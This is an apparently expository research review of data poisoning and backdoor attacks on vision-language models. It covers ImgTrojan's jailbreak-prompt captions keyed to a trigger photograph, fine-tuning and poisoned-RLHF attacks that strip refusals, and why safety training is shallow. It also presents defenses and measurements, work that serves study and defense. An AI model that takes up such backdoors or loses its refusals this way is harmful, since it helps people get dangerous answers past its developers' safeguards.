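# Poisoned image–caption data that disables safety behavior in vision-language models

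## How vision-language models learn from captioned images and where refusals come from

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It learns to connect the two from large collections of captioned images, many of which come from the web or from datasets that researchers share. Data poisoning means changing part of a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In the form this report covers, an attacker replaces the captions of a few images with text that gets the model to give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse.

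In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) poisoned LLaVA-1.5, an open model popular with researchers, by planting jailbreak prompts as captions in its training data. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The poisoned model complied with a harmful request when the user uploaded a particular ordinary photograph, with nothing hidden in its pixels, but behaved normally with a different photograph. Because the photograph replaces the jailbreak prompt, the request itself is the only suspicious text left for a text filter to catch.

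### Three parts and two stages of training

LLaVA, the forerunner of LLaVA-1.5, has the usual design. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by joining two existing networks with a small new one. The vision encoder, CLIP, had already been trained to match pictures with text. It turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing its contents. The language backbone is an ordinary language model, the open chat model Vicuna. The projector is the small new network that turns the encoder's output into inputs the backbone can process.

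In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix W that converts the image features Z into H = W·Z. Each vector in H has the same length as the vectors the backbone uses to represent words. The backbone then processes H together with the user's question, much as if the image were extra words in the prompt.

Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and the backbone stay frozen and only W changes. Liu and colleagues turned 595,000 image–caption pairs into one-turn dialogues. In each, the instruction was a request to describe the image briefly, and the correct answer was the original caption. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the aim of this stage as getting the language model to reconstruct captions from the projector's output.

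The second stage is visual instruction tuning, in which the model learns to follow instructions about images from image–instruction–answer examples. Training now updates the projector and the whole backbone, while the encoder stays frozen. The first LLaVA used 158,000 such examples, which GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates without seeing the images.

LLaVA-1.5 followed the same plan on a larger scale. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a two-layer projector, a higher-resolution image encoder, 558,000 image–caption pairs for the first stage and 665,000 examples for the second. Training took about a day on eight A100 GPUs and used only public data, which largely explains why so many attack experiments use this model.

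A poisoned caption in the first training stage can alter only the projector, because the weights that produce refusals are frozen. Those weights can change in the second stage, which Tao and colleagues mainly targeted.

Updating every weight in a backbone takes a lot of memory, so many experimenters use LoRA, a method that needs less. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A 4,096 by 4,096 W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. On the language model GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

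Freezing W₀ does not protect the behavior stored in it, because the model uses the sum W₀ + BA, and BA can override what W₀ would have done alone. Tao and colleagues trained with LoRA, while *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, fully updated the backbone and projector in most of its experiments. Comparisons of their results need to account for this difference.

### What the training loss rewards

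Both stages minimize the same quantity, the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the image and the instruction. Call the image v, the instruction q, and the tokens of the answer (words or pieces of words) a₁ to a_L. The loss for one example is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | v, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to L.

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next token in the training answer, and θ is the set of weights being trained, which is W in the first stage and both W and the backbone in the second. The loss includes only the answer's tokens, not the instruction's.

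A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and one to which it gave 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum, which makes the recorded answer more probable for that image and instruction. The loss doesn't measure whether the answer describes the image, or whether it is true or harmless. If the caption of a beach photograph were replaced with a paragraph of tax law or a jailbreak prompt, training would make the model more likely to produce that text when shown the photograph.

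The behavior attaches to one photograph because only the image distinguishes the poisoned pair from the rest of the data. In caption training, thousands of clean pairs share much the same instruction, a request to describe the image, so the model cannot use the instruction to predict when to produce the strange text. It reaches a low loss on the whole dataset by tying that text to the poisoned pair's image while describing all other images as before.

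The loss also produces a larger gradient for a surprising caption than for a predictable one. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is close to −1 when the model thought the token very unlikely and close to 0 when it expected the token. That gives some reason to think a handful of poisoned pairs with unexpected captions could affect the model even among thousands of clean ones, though the formula doesn't show how few would be enough.

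After reciting a jailbreak prompt, a model must still treat its own recitation as an instruction before it will answer a harmful request. Whether it does so has to be tested by experiment. Some attacks skip this step by planting harmful completions, which are training answers that comply with a harmful request. Lowering the loss on these examples directly trains the model to comply.

### How developers train refusals

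A language model trained only to predict web text does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, describes three steps. First, the developers add adversarial prompts paired with safe answers to the fine-tuning data, so the model learns refusals the same way it learns other answers. They then train a separate reward model to score answers for safety and use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to push the chat model toward high scores. Finally, they use context distillation, in which the model generates answers with a safety reminder placed before the prompt and is then fine-tuned on those answers without the reminder. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) notes in its survey of these methods that developers also include borderline prompts, harmless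 requests that look like harmful ones, to keep the model from refusing too much.

The same survey describes a disagreement about how deeply such training changes a model. Some researchers think fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around capabilities that remain intact, while others have found changes in the capabilities and internal representations themselves. This matters for poisoning because a wrapper should take little further training to remove.

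Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA, is a base model fine-tuned on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. It did not go through Meta's safety process, and its refusals are presumably imitations of ChatGPT's. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested two backbones, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 chat, on a standard set of 500 harmful instructions, each with an added line telling the model to open its answer with agreement. Vicuna failed to refuse 69.42% of them, compared with 7.50% for Llama 2 chat. An attack on LLaVA-1.5 therefore starts with a model whose refusals were already easy to bypass.

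When developers added vision to such backbones, they mostly added no new safety data. According to Zong and colleagues, the backbone had usually already had its safety training, and the visual data came from ordinary tasks such as captioning and answering questions about pictures. Developers were trying to improve those abilities. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on twelve benchmarks, none of which measures refusals. For the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues listed two precautions against malicious input, a filter on the user's text and another on uploaded images, both of which act after training. There was also little safety data to add. Zong and colleagues believed that their dataset of 2,000 images, published in February 2024, was the first made for safety training of vision-language models.

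Leaving safety to the backbone works only if it still refuses harmful requests after visual training, and *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) is among the works reporting that adding vision disrupts these refusals. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern vision-language models as having some safety tuning of their own. LLaVA-1.5 was built in an older way with fewer safeguards, so results on it may not hold as strongly for newer models.

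### Jailbreak prompts, adversarial images, poisoning and backdoors

A jailbreak prompt works at inference time, while the model is in use. It does not change the model's weights, and anyone who reads the conversation can see it.

An adversarial image also works at inference time, without changing the model's weights. The attacker starts with a picture and uses the model's gradients to find pixel changes that make harmful text more likely. The original picture would not have this effect. Computing the changes normally requires access to the weights of the model or a similar one.

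In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, so the model comes out of training with different weights. A backdoor is misbehavior learned in training that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Poisoning is one way to install a backdoor, but either can occur without the other. Poisoned data may make a model worse on every input, with no trigger, and someone who runs the training can install a backdoor with a specially written loss function. *BackdoorVLM* calls the latter a training-level attack. In a data-level attack, the poisoned examples pass through the same loss as the clean ones, and the attacker cannot give them extra weight.

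*ImgTrojan* poisons the training data with a jailbreak prompt, creating a backdoor triggered by an unaltered photograph. Other attacks add a small patch or faint pattern to the picture, so that any image with that mark becomes a trigger.

### Counting the poison and scoring the attack

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poison ratio is their share of all training examples. In the largest of their poisoned datasets Tao and colleagues replaced the captions of 92 images out of 9,198, which gives a poison count of 92 and a poison ratio of 1%. With one poisoned image the ratio is 0.011%. (Their summary of the dataset prints these ratios as 0.01% and 0.0001%, which are fractions with a stray percent sign, and a reader who takes them at face value will think the poison a hundred times more dilute than it was.)

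*BackdoorVLM* added 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones, again about 1%, though the count is more than twice as high. In the second stage of LLaVA-1.5, which uses 665,000 examples, 1% would be 6,650 examples, while 92 examples would be only 0.014%. A large dataset is therefore much harder to poison if the attack needs a fixed ratio than if it needs a fixed count.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers rather than refuses, as scored by a stated judge. Testing for a backdoor requires measuring this rate both with and without the trigger image. If the model answers 90 of 120 harmful requests with the trigger and 6 without it, the rates are 75% and 5%, and the difference is evidence that the image affects whether the model refuses. A rate of 75% in both cases would suggest a general loss of refusals.

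The choice of judge can change these figures greatly. Tao and colleagues put harmful requests directly to an unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and had two other models label the answers. The attack success rate was 21.6% by ChatGPT's labels and 0.9% by those of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. Zong and colleagues used a cruder test for their main results, counting any answer that contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a rambling non-answer would count as a success. *BackdoorVLM* checks whether the answer begins with the stock opening used in its poisoned examples or the one used in its refusals. A twenty-point difference between two papers may therefore come from the scoring alone.

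### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. The attacker in *ImgTrojan* can add or alter some of the training pairs, for instance in a dataset with many contributors, but cannot see the weights or gradients or control how the model is trained. Once the model is in use, the attacker can show it a chosen image, which in this attack is the exact image from the poisoned pair.

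Poisoning training data takes far less technical access than making an adversarial image, but much more patience than typing a jailbreak prompt, because the attacker has to plant the poisoned pairs before training begins, and a developer has to pick up that dataset and leave them in. Tao and colleagues assume that developers will not filter for maximum safety because it takes too much computing power. This looks like the easiest of their assumptions for a developer to prove wrong, at least for a small fine-tuning set.

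The person who shows the model the trigger image is usually the attacker or someone the attacker gave it to, so the main danger is that the model helps people who already want harmful answers. Someone who found the photograph by chance and asked for a description could get the planted jailbreak prompt instead of a caption, and might well report it.

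## 2023: fine-tuning is found to undo a language model's refusals

Before anyone planted jailbreak prompts in image captions, researchers working only with text had found that a little fine-tuning could undo a language model's refusals. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and comes from models that are long out of date, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but researchers studying images reused many of the methods and explanations.

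### Harmful, obedient and ordinary training data

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to modify. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Only answers that scored 5, the most harmful, counted toward the attack success rate.

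The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first was 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful completions, none of which overlapped with the test. The second was ten "identity-shifting" examples, which contained no harmful requests but trained the model to describe itself as wholly obedient and to open its answers by agreeing. The third was ordinary data from Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of instructions and answers.

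| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 chat (7B), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
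| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama 2. Adding refusals to the training data made the fine-tuned model safer, but not as safe as the original. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with 23.0% of the test requests.

The identity-shifting examples would be hard to filter out of training data, because neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The test used the same obedience-themed system prompt before and after training. Both original models had a rate of 0% under that prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain the change.

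Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, datasets not designed to weaken safety, still did so to a lesser degree. The amount of damage depended on the training settings. Qi and colleagues first trained Llama 2 with the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful, perhaps because larger, noisier updates moved the weights further from where safety training had left them. Extra epochs did not reliably increase the harm, probably because an overtrained model answers all requests badly, including harmful ones.

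Later models have the same problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4% by fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. Their settings were harsh enough to also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

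### Making compliance depend on a trigger

A developer can easily catch a model that complies with every harmful request by sending it a few, but a backdoored model can pass that test.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, had already shown that a phrase could work as a trigger across many tasks. They trained versions of T5, an open language model, on roughly 5,000 examples from ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity. About 100 of these (2%) were poisoned to link a chosen phrase to positive labels. The model labeled 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive on thirteen tasks absent from the training data. The figure was still 55.6% when every poisoned example had a correct label. In a second attack, the trigger made the model give useless answers, often just a character or two long.

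The experiments by Wan and colleagues aimed to produce biased or broken output and did not involve refusals, though people sometimes cite them for the claim that 100 examples can poison a language model. High loss also made the mislabeled poison fairly conspicuous, and Wan and colleagues removed half of it by dropping the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss.

Qi and colleagues applied the idea to refusals in their October 2023 paper. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on their 100 harmful requests and harmful completions, with three nonsense words added to the end of each request, plus 100 harmful requests without those words, paired with refusals. The fine-tuned model complied with 4.2% of the test requests as written and 63.3% when the three words followed them.

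A month later, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attacked RLHF by poisoning the human preference data used to train the reward model. They assumed that the attacker is one of the annotators, who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They tested the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a public set of human judgments from Anthropic.

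The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller one scored the safer answer higher 73.3% of the time when the secret word was present. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, that fell to 42.5%, while accuracy on normal prompts did not fall. The chat model was much harder to corrupt. For both model sizes, about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, had to be poisoned before the word reliably unlocked harmful answers. One reason is that the attacker has less control in the second stage, where the chat model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them.

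A poisoning ratio of 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on one topic, such as murder, or if reinforcement learning ran for two epochs. Two epochs at 3% still worked less well than one at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr suspected that the ratio mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model processed in training. Experiments in October 2025 cast doubt on this view.

The two backdoor papers disagree on whether supervised fine-tuning alone can produce a trigger that works on new prompts. This matters for captions because caption training uses the same kind of loss. Rando and Tramèr also trained models on their poisoned data with only supervised fine-tuning. At ratios of 5% and 10%, the trigger did not work on new prompts, and they concluded that reinforcement learning was what made their backdoor general. But Qi and colleagues had used only supervised fine-tuning, and their trigger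 worked on requests the model had never seen.

Qi and colleagues started with a finished chat model and poisoned half of a tiny dataset, whereas Rando and Tramèr started with a base model, mixed the poison into tens of thousands of clean conversations, and scored answers with a reward model instead of GPT-4. The poison ratio is the obvious possible explanation for the different results, but neither experiment isolates it. The earlier result was not specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo, since a 2024 repeat on Llama 2 chat with the same kind of data gave 90.9% with the trigger and 7.6% without.

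### Why refusals are so easily lost

That repeat comes from the paper that set out the leading explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose x is a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability of the whole answer is

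p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then looks safe, but if anything gets it past the opening, it may continue much as a model without safety training would.

Several measurements are consistent with this. Llama 2 chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but this dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the experimenters started its answer with a refusal phrase. It could already continue a refusal but did not reliably start one. When the experimenters compared the two models' token-by-token predictions along harmful answers, the largest differences were in the first few positions. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama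 2 chat gave a harmful completion 42.1% of the time.

The small gradient on expected tokens helps explain this, since a refusal is fairly predictable after its first words. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than a constant times √(2ε), so nearly all the learning is concentrated on the opening tokens. Real models give later tokens probabilities nearer 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealized version of what they do.

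The account explains the harmful examples of 2023 well. A safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the opening of a harmful completion, so the gradient is largest there, where the refusal is stored. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 chat from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The account also fits the identity-shifting data, which directly trained the model to open its responses agreeably.

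Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken refusals. Chat models learn to begin normal answers with a cheerful phrase, while many datasets go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues measured large gradients on the first tokens of ordinary data too, and suggested that the resulting updates also disturb the openings of refusals. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

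They then tested the idea by protecting the opening during fine-tuning. Their modified loss multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2σ(β · [log p_original − log p_new]),

where the two probabilities are those that the original and the fine-tuned model give the training token, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model comes to favor the token more than the original did. A large β makes it shrink quickly. With large values for the first five tokens and a small one afterwards, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. For the backdoor with its trigger present, it was 10.9% instead of 90.9%. A small β at every position left these rates at 86.2% and 74.4%, so protecting the opening made most of the difference.

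The same experiment is less convincing for harmless data, because the protected runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. That change alone, with the ordinary loss, cut the rate of harmful answers after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%. It made no difference with harmful examples, where the rate was 89.4%. Harmless data may therefore weaken refusals mainly through a few oversized early updates, which a careful developer can avoid, while harmful completions keep weakening them for as long as training continues.

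Deeper safety training also worked better against some attacks than others. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. After that, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer worked 2.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on the summaries raised the attack success rate to only 2.1%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%, and the triggered backdoor still reached 80.0%. The deeper training was added to a finished model, and it might work better if included from the start. Even so, shallow safety training seems to be only part of why poisoned data works, because fine-tuning can remove a deep refusal as well as a shallow one.

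"Shallow" also understates what the model knows. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusing survived harmless fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful content becomes easier to detect in a model's internal states as an answer goes on. Better training can help the model use more of that knowledge. Between positions 20 and 100, the staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

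*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, based on the geometry of the weights. It argues that fine-tuning may at first avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss gradually steers it into them, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Such growth should start slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the dialogue summaries, where most of the harm came in the first ten steps. It could still describe damage that builds up over longer training.

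### Two questions for images

In an early test in 2023, Qi and colleagues examined whether harmless visual training would weaken a backbone's refusals, as training on Alpaca and Dolly had. They connected Llama 2 chat to a CLIP image encoder and trained it for one epoch on LLaVA's visual instruction data. Its attack success rate rose from 0% to 18.8%, slightly above the figure for Alpaca. The experiment could not separate the effect of the images from that of further training on ordinary answers.

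The other question was whether an image could replace the nonsense words. Image triggers are older than text ones. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces the first backdoor in a deep neural network to a 2017 experiment in which digital stickers on stop signs made an image classifier misread them. That trigger only had to change a label, but an image that elicited harmful answers would have to override refusals the backbone had learned from text, including for requests that weren't in the poisoned data.

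## 2024: training a model to see weakens its refusals, even with harmless data

Visual instruction tuning is normally benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that developers intend to be harmless and that contains no planted attack. The 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues had suggested that it could still weaken refusals. In 2024, three research groups compared vision-language models with their backbones, and each found the vision-language model more willing to answer harmful requests.

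The cause was less clear. If a few stray harmful samples in LLaVA's data caused most of the weakening, a few samples planted by an attacker might weaken refusals much more. If ordinary captions and questions caused it, some of the harm that experimenters measure in a poisoned model would have happened without the poison.

### Text requests before and after visual training

Zong and colleagues published the first of these comparisons in February 2024. They sent the same text, without an image, to each backbone and to the vision-language model built on it, so any difference had to come from changes to the backbone's weights. They used the 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench described earlier, with and without the added line asking for agreement. They also used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process.

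The table gives the share of requests that each model answered. The "cleaned" models are versions of LLaVA-1.5 that Zong and colleagues retrained after removing harmful samples from the data.

| Model | AdvBench, as written | AdvBench, added line | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (backbone) | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
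| LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna 13B (backbone) | 0.4% | 49.8% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.1% | 74.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, cleaned | 1.7% | 63.5% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B (backbone) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

The vision-language models answered more harmful requests in every comparison. They also answered more of the safe questions, so visual training seems to have made them more likely to answer in general. Extensive safety training in the backbone gave limited protection. Llama 2 chat refused every AdvBench request as written, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, answered 19.0% of them.

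Some of these increases depend on scoring answers by whether they contain refusal phrases. When Zong and colleagues used the classifier Llama-Guard to judge the same tests, the 7B model's rate with the added line barely changed (81.0% to 81.2%), and the 13B model's rate on unsafe XSTest questions stayed at 1.0%. The increases for MiniGPT-v2 remained, including one from 2.1% to 12.5% on AdvBench as written.

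*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2024) reported a much larger loss of safety on harder text tests. The researchers trained Llama 2 chat with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe after filtering unsafe material out of the data. The average attack success rate across two tests, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. It rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which draws on jailbreak tactics that people have used in practice. The model's refusals of safe XSTest questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%.

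Researchers have offered three main explanations for such losses. The model may learn to comply from harmful samples that developers overlooked in the training data. It may forget how to refuse while it learns other tasks. Or an image in the input may shift the model's internal states away from the region where it learned to refuse. All three can be true at once, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

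### Harmful samples already in the data

Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training data, and it flagged 247 samples as unsafe. That is about 0.04% if all of them came from the 665,000 second-stage examples. The classifier misses some harmful text, so the true number is probably higher. The flagged samples included sexual material, insults to religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and several kinds of jailbreak prompt. So the standard dataset for poisoning experiments already contained some jailbreak prompts that no attacker had added.

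Retraining without the flagged samples reversed only about a quarter of the increase in unsafe answers. The 7B model's backbone answered 9.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions, and visual training raised that to 26.5%. The model retrained on the cleaned data answered 22.5%. With 200 questions in the test, that 4-point drop represents eight answers.

Cleaning made a bigger difference to the 13B model on AdvBench with the added line. The rate had risen from the backbone's 49.8% to 74.2%, but the cleaned model's rate was 63.5%, so cleaning removed about 44% of the rise. Across the six comparisons in the table, the share removed ranges from about a fifth to nearly four fifths, though the highest figure is based on only seven questions. Llama-Guard's scores are even less consistent. By its count, the cleaned 7B model answered more of the plain AdvBench requests than the original did, 9.4% against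 6.9%.

The flagged samples seem to have weakened refusals most under LoRA. The LoRA version of the 7B model answered 31.0% of the unsafe XSTest questions, compared with 26.5% for the fully fine-tuned version. After cleaning, the two were about equal, at 21.5% and 22.5%. On AdvBench with the added line, cleaning lowered the 13B LoRA model's rate from 82.7% to 63.3%, level with the fully fine-tuned version. Zong and colleagues concluded that LoRA picks up a small number of harmful examples more readily than full fine-tuning does. The learning rate may be part of the reason, since their later LoRA runs on LLaVA-1.5 used a rate 20 times as high as the one for full fine-tuning. The result is relevant to *ImgTrojan*, whose experiments used LoRA.

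Later work gives less support to the idea that harmful samples are the main cause. Lee and colleagues removed every training example that Llama Guard 3 or an explicit-image detector flagged, and refusals still collapsed. So harmful samples are not necessary for a large loss of refusals, unless both filters missed a great deal. But Lee and colleagues did not report results for the same model trained on unfiltered data, so the effect of the filtering is unknown. They also describe a replication on Vicuna, where the rate rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. Its scores are identical to those they list for the public LLaVA-1.5, whose developers had not filtered the data this way, so it may not be a separate test of safe data.

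Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, used a newer classifier that reads both text and images to filter harmful samples out of LLaVA's data. They tested the retrained models on harmful requests that came with images. The 7B model's attack success rate was 64.3% with the original data and 65.7% with the filtered data, and the 13B model's rate also barely changed. Zong and colleagues had tested text alone, which may explain why cleaning helped in their case but not here. Removing harmful samples could protect some of the refusals the backbone learned from text but not help with image requests, which it had never learned to refuse.

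### Forgetting how to refuse

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues proposed the forgetting explanation in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024), where they suggested treating refusal as a task like any other. Neural networks tend to lose a skill when later training doesn't exercise it, and visual instruction tuning trains the backbone on a new kind of input with few examples of refusals. The paper did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the weaker refusals of text requests seen after training on filtered data.

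It is less certain whether the model forgets other things too. In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, visual training cut the 7B model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 48.6% to 36.5%, which looks like broad forgetting. Lee and colleagues found no such drop in Llama 2 chat, which averaged 51.4% on seven tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages both before and after visual training. If forgetting weakened that model's refusals, it would have to be selective. One plausible reason is that a model uses its knowledge and reasoning to answer questions about pictures but almost never has to refuse them.

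Lee and colleagues also looked for where in the network the loss occurs. Other researchers had identified layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 chat as especially important for recognizing and refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues gave the model harmful questions before and after visual training and compared its internal states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

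The deepest layers changed most, but the refusals do not seem to have been lost there. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Attack success rate, text | Attack success rate, images | Accuracy on visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

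Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, and it did not harm the model's visual ability. On text requests, it closed about a third of the gap between the fully trained model and the backbone's 10.4%, but it helped little with images. (The fully trained model scores 58.6% here and 54.4% in the main results, and Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference.) Changes in those layers therefore explain some of the loss on text requests but little of the failure with images.

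### What an image in the prompt changes

Lee and colleagues' vision-language version of Llama 2 chat gave unsafe answers 96.2% of the time on three sets of harmful requests with images. The backbone cannot process images, so it provides no baseline. The 54.4% on text isn't a fair comparison because those tests used different requests.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three vision-language models with their language-model backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked every model the same 40 questions on eight prohibited topics, first plainly and then with each of four jailbreak prompts. Each vision-language model answered every version twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a blank white image. The researchers labeled all 1,800 responses by hand as refusal, neutral, harmful or not applicable.

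All three vision-language models gave harmful responses more often than their backbones. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 27.5 percentage points higher than Vicuna's with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points higher without them. Six points is only two or three questions out of 40, so the result without jailbreak prompts is weak for this pair. The labels were also somewhat uncertain, since the annotators' agreement on a sample of 100 responses was 0.674, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

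With plain questions, a relevant picture led to more harmful answers than a blank one, but with jailbreak prompts the blank image led to more. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggested that a meaningful picture competes with the jailbreak prompt for influence over the answer. They did not test the vision-language models on text alone, so they could not separate the effect of the image from that of the changed weights.

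Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, did include that condition. They used 1,110 harmful requests that each came with an ordinary photograph but made sense without it. The 7B LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of them with the photograph and 1.91% without. The rate was 5.52% with a written caption in place of the photograph and 56.87% with a blank image. The presence of an image evidently mattered much more than its content.

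They call the 1.91% the safety of the backbone, but it comes from the same fully trained LLaVA-1.5 given text only. It therefore doesn't measure how much visual training had already weakened the model's refusals. It does show that a model can refuse most harmful requests in plain text and still lose those refusals when someone attaches a picture. The difference was smaller with 330 jailbreak prompts, where the rates were 21.52% with a related picture and 12.73% with text alone.

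Their explanation is that the backbone learned to refuse on text, and an image moves its internal states to a region where that training has less effect. When they plotted the final states, inputs with and without images formed clearly separate clusters. They then tried moving the states back. Write h(v, q) for the model's internal state given image v and request q, h(q) for its state given the request alone, and v₀ for a meaningless image. The corrected state is

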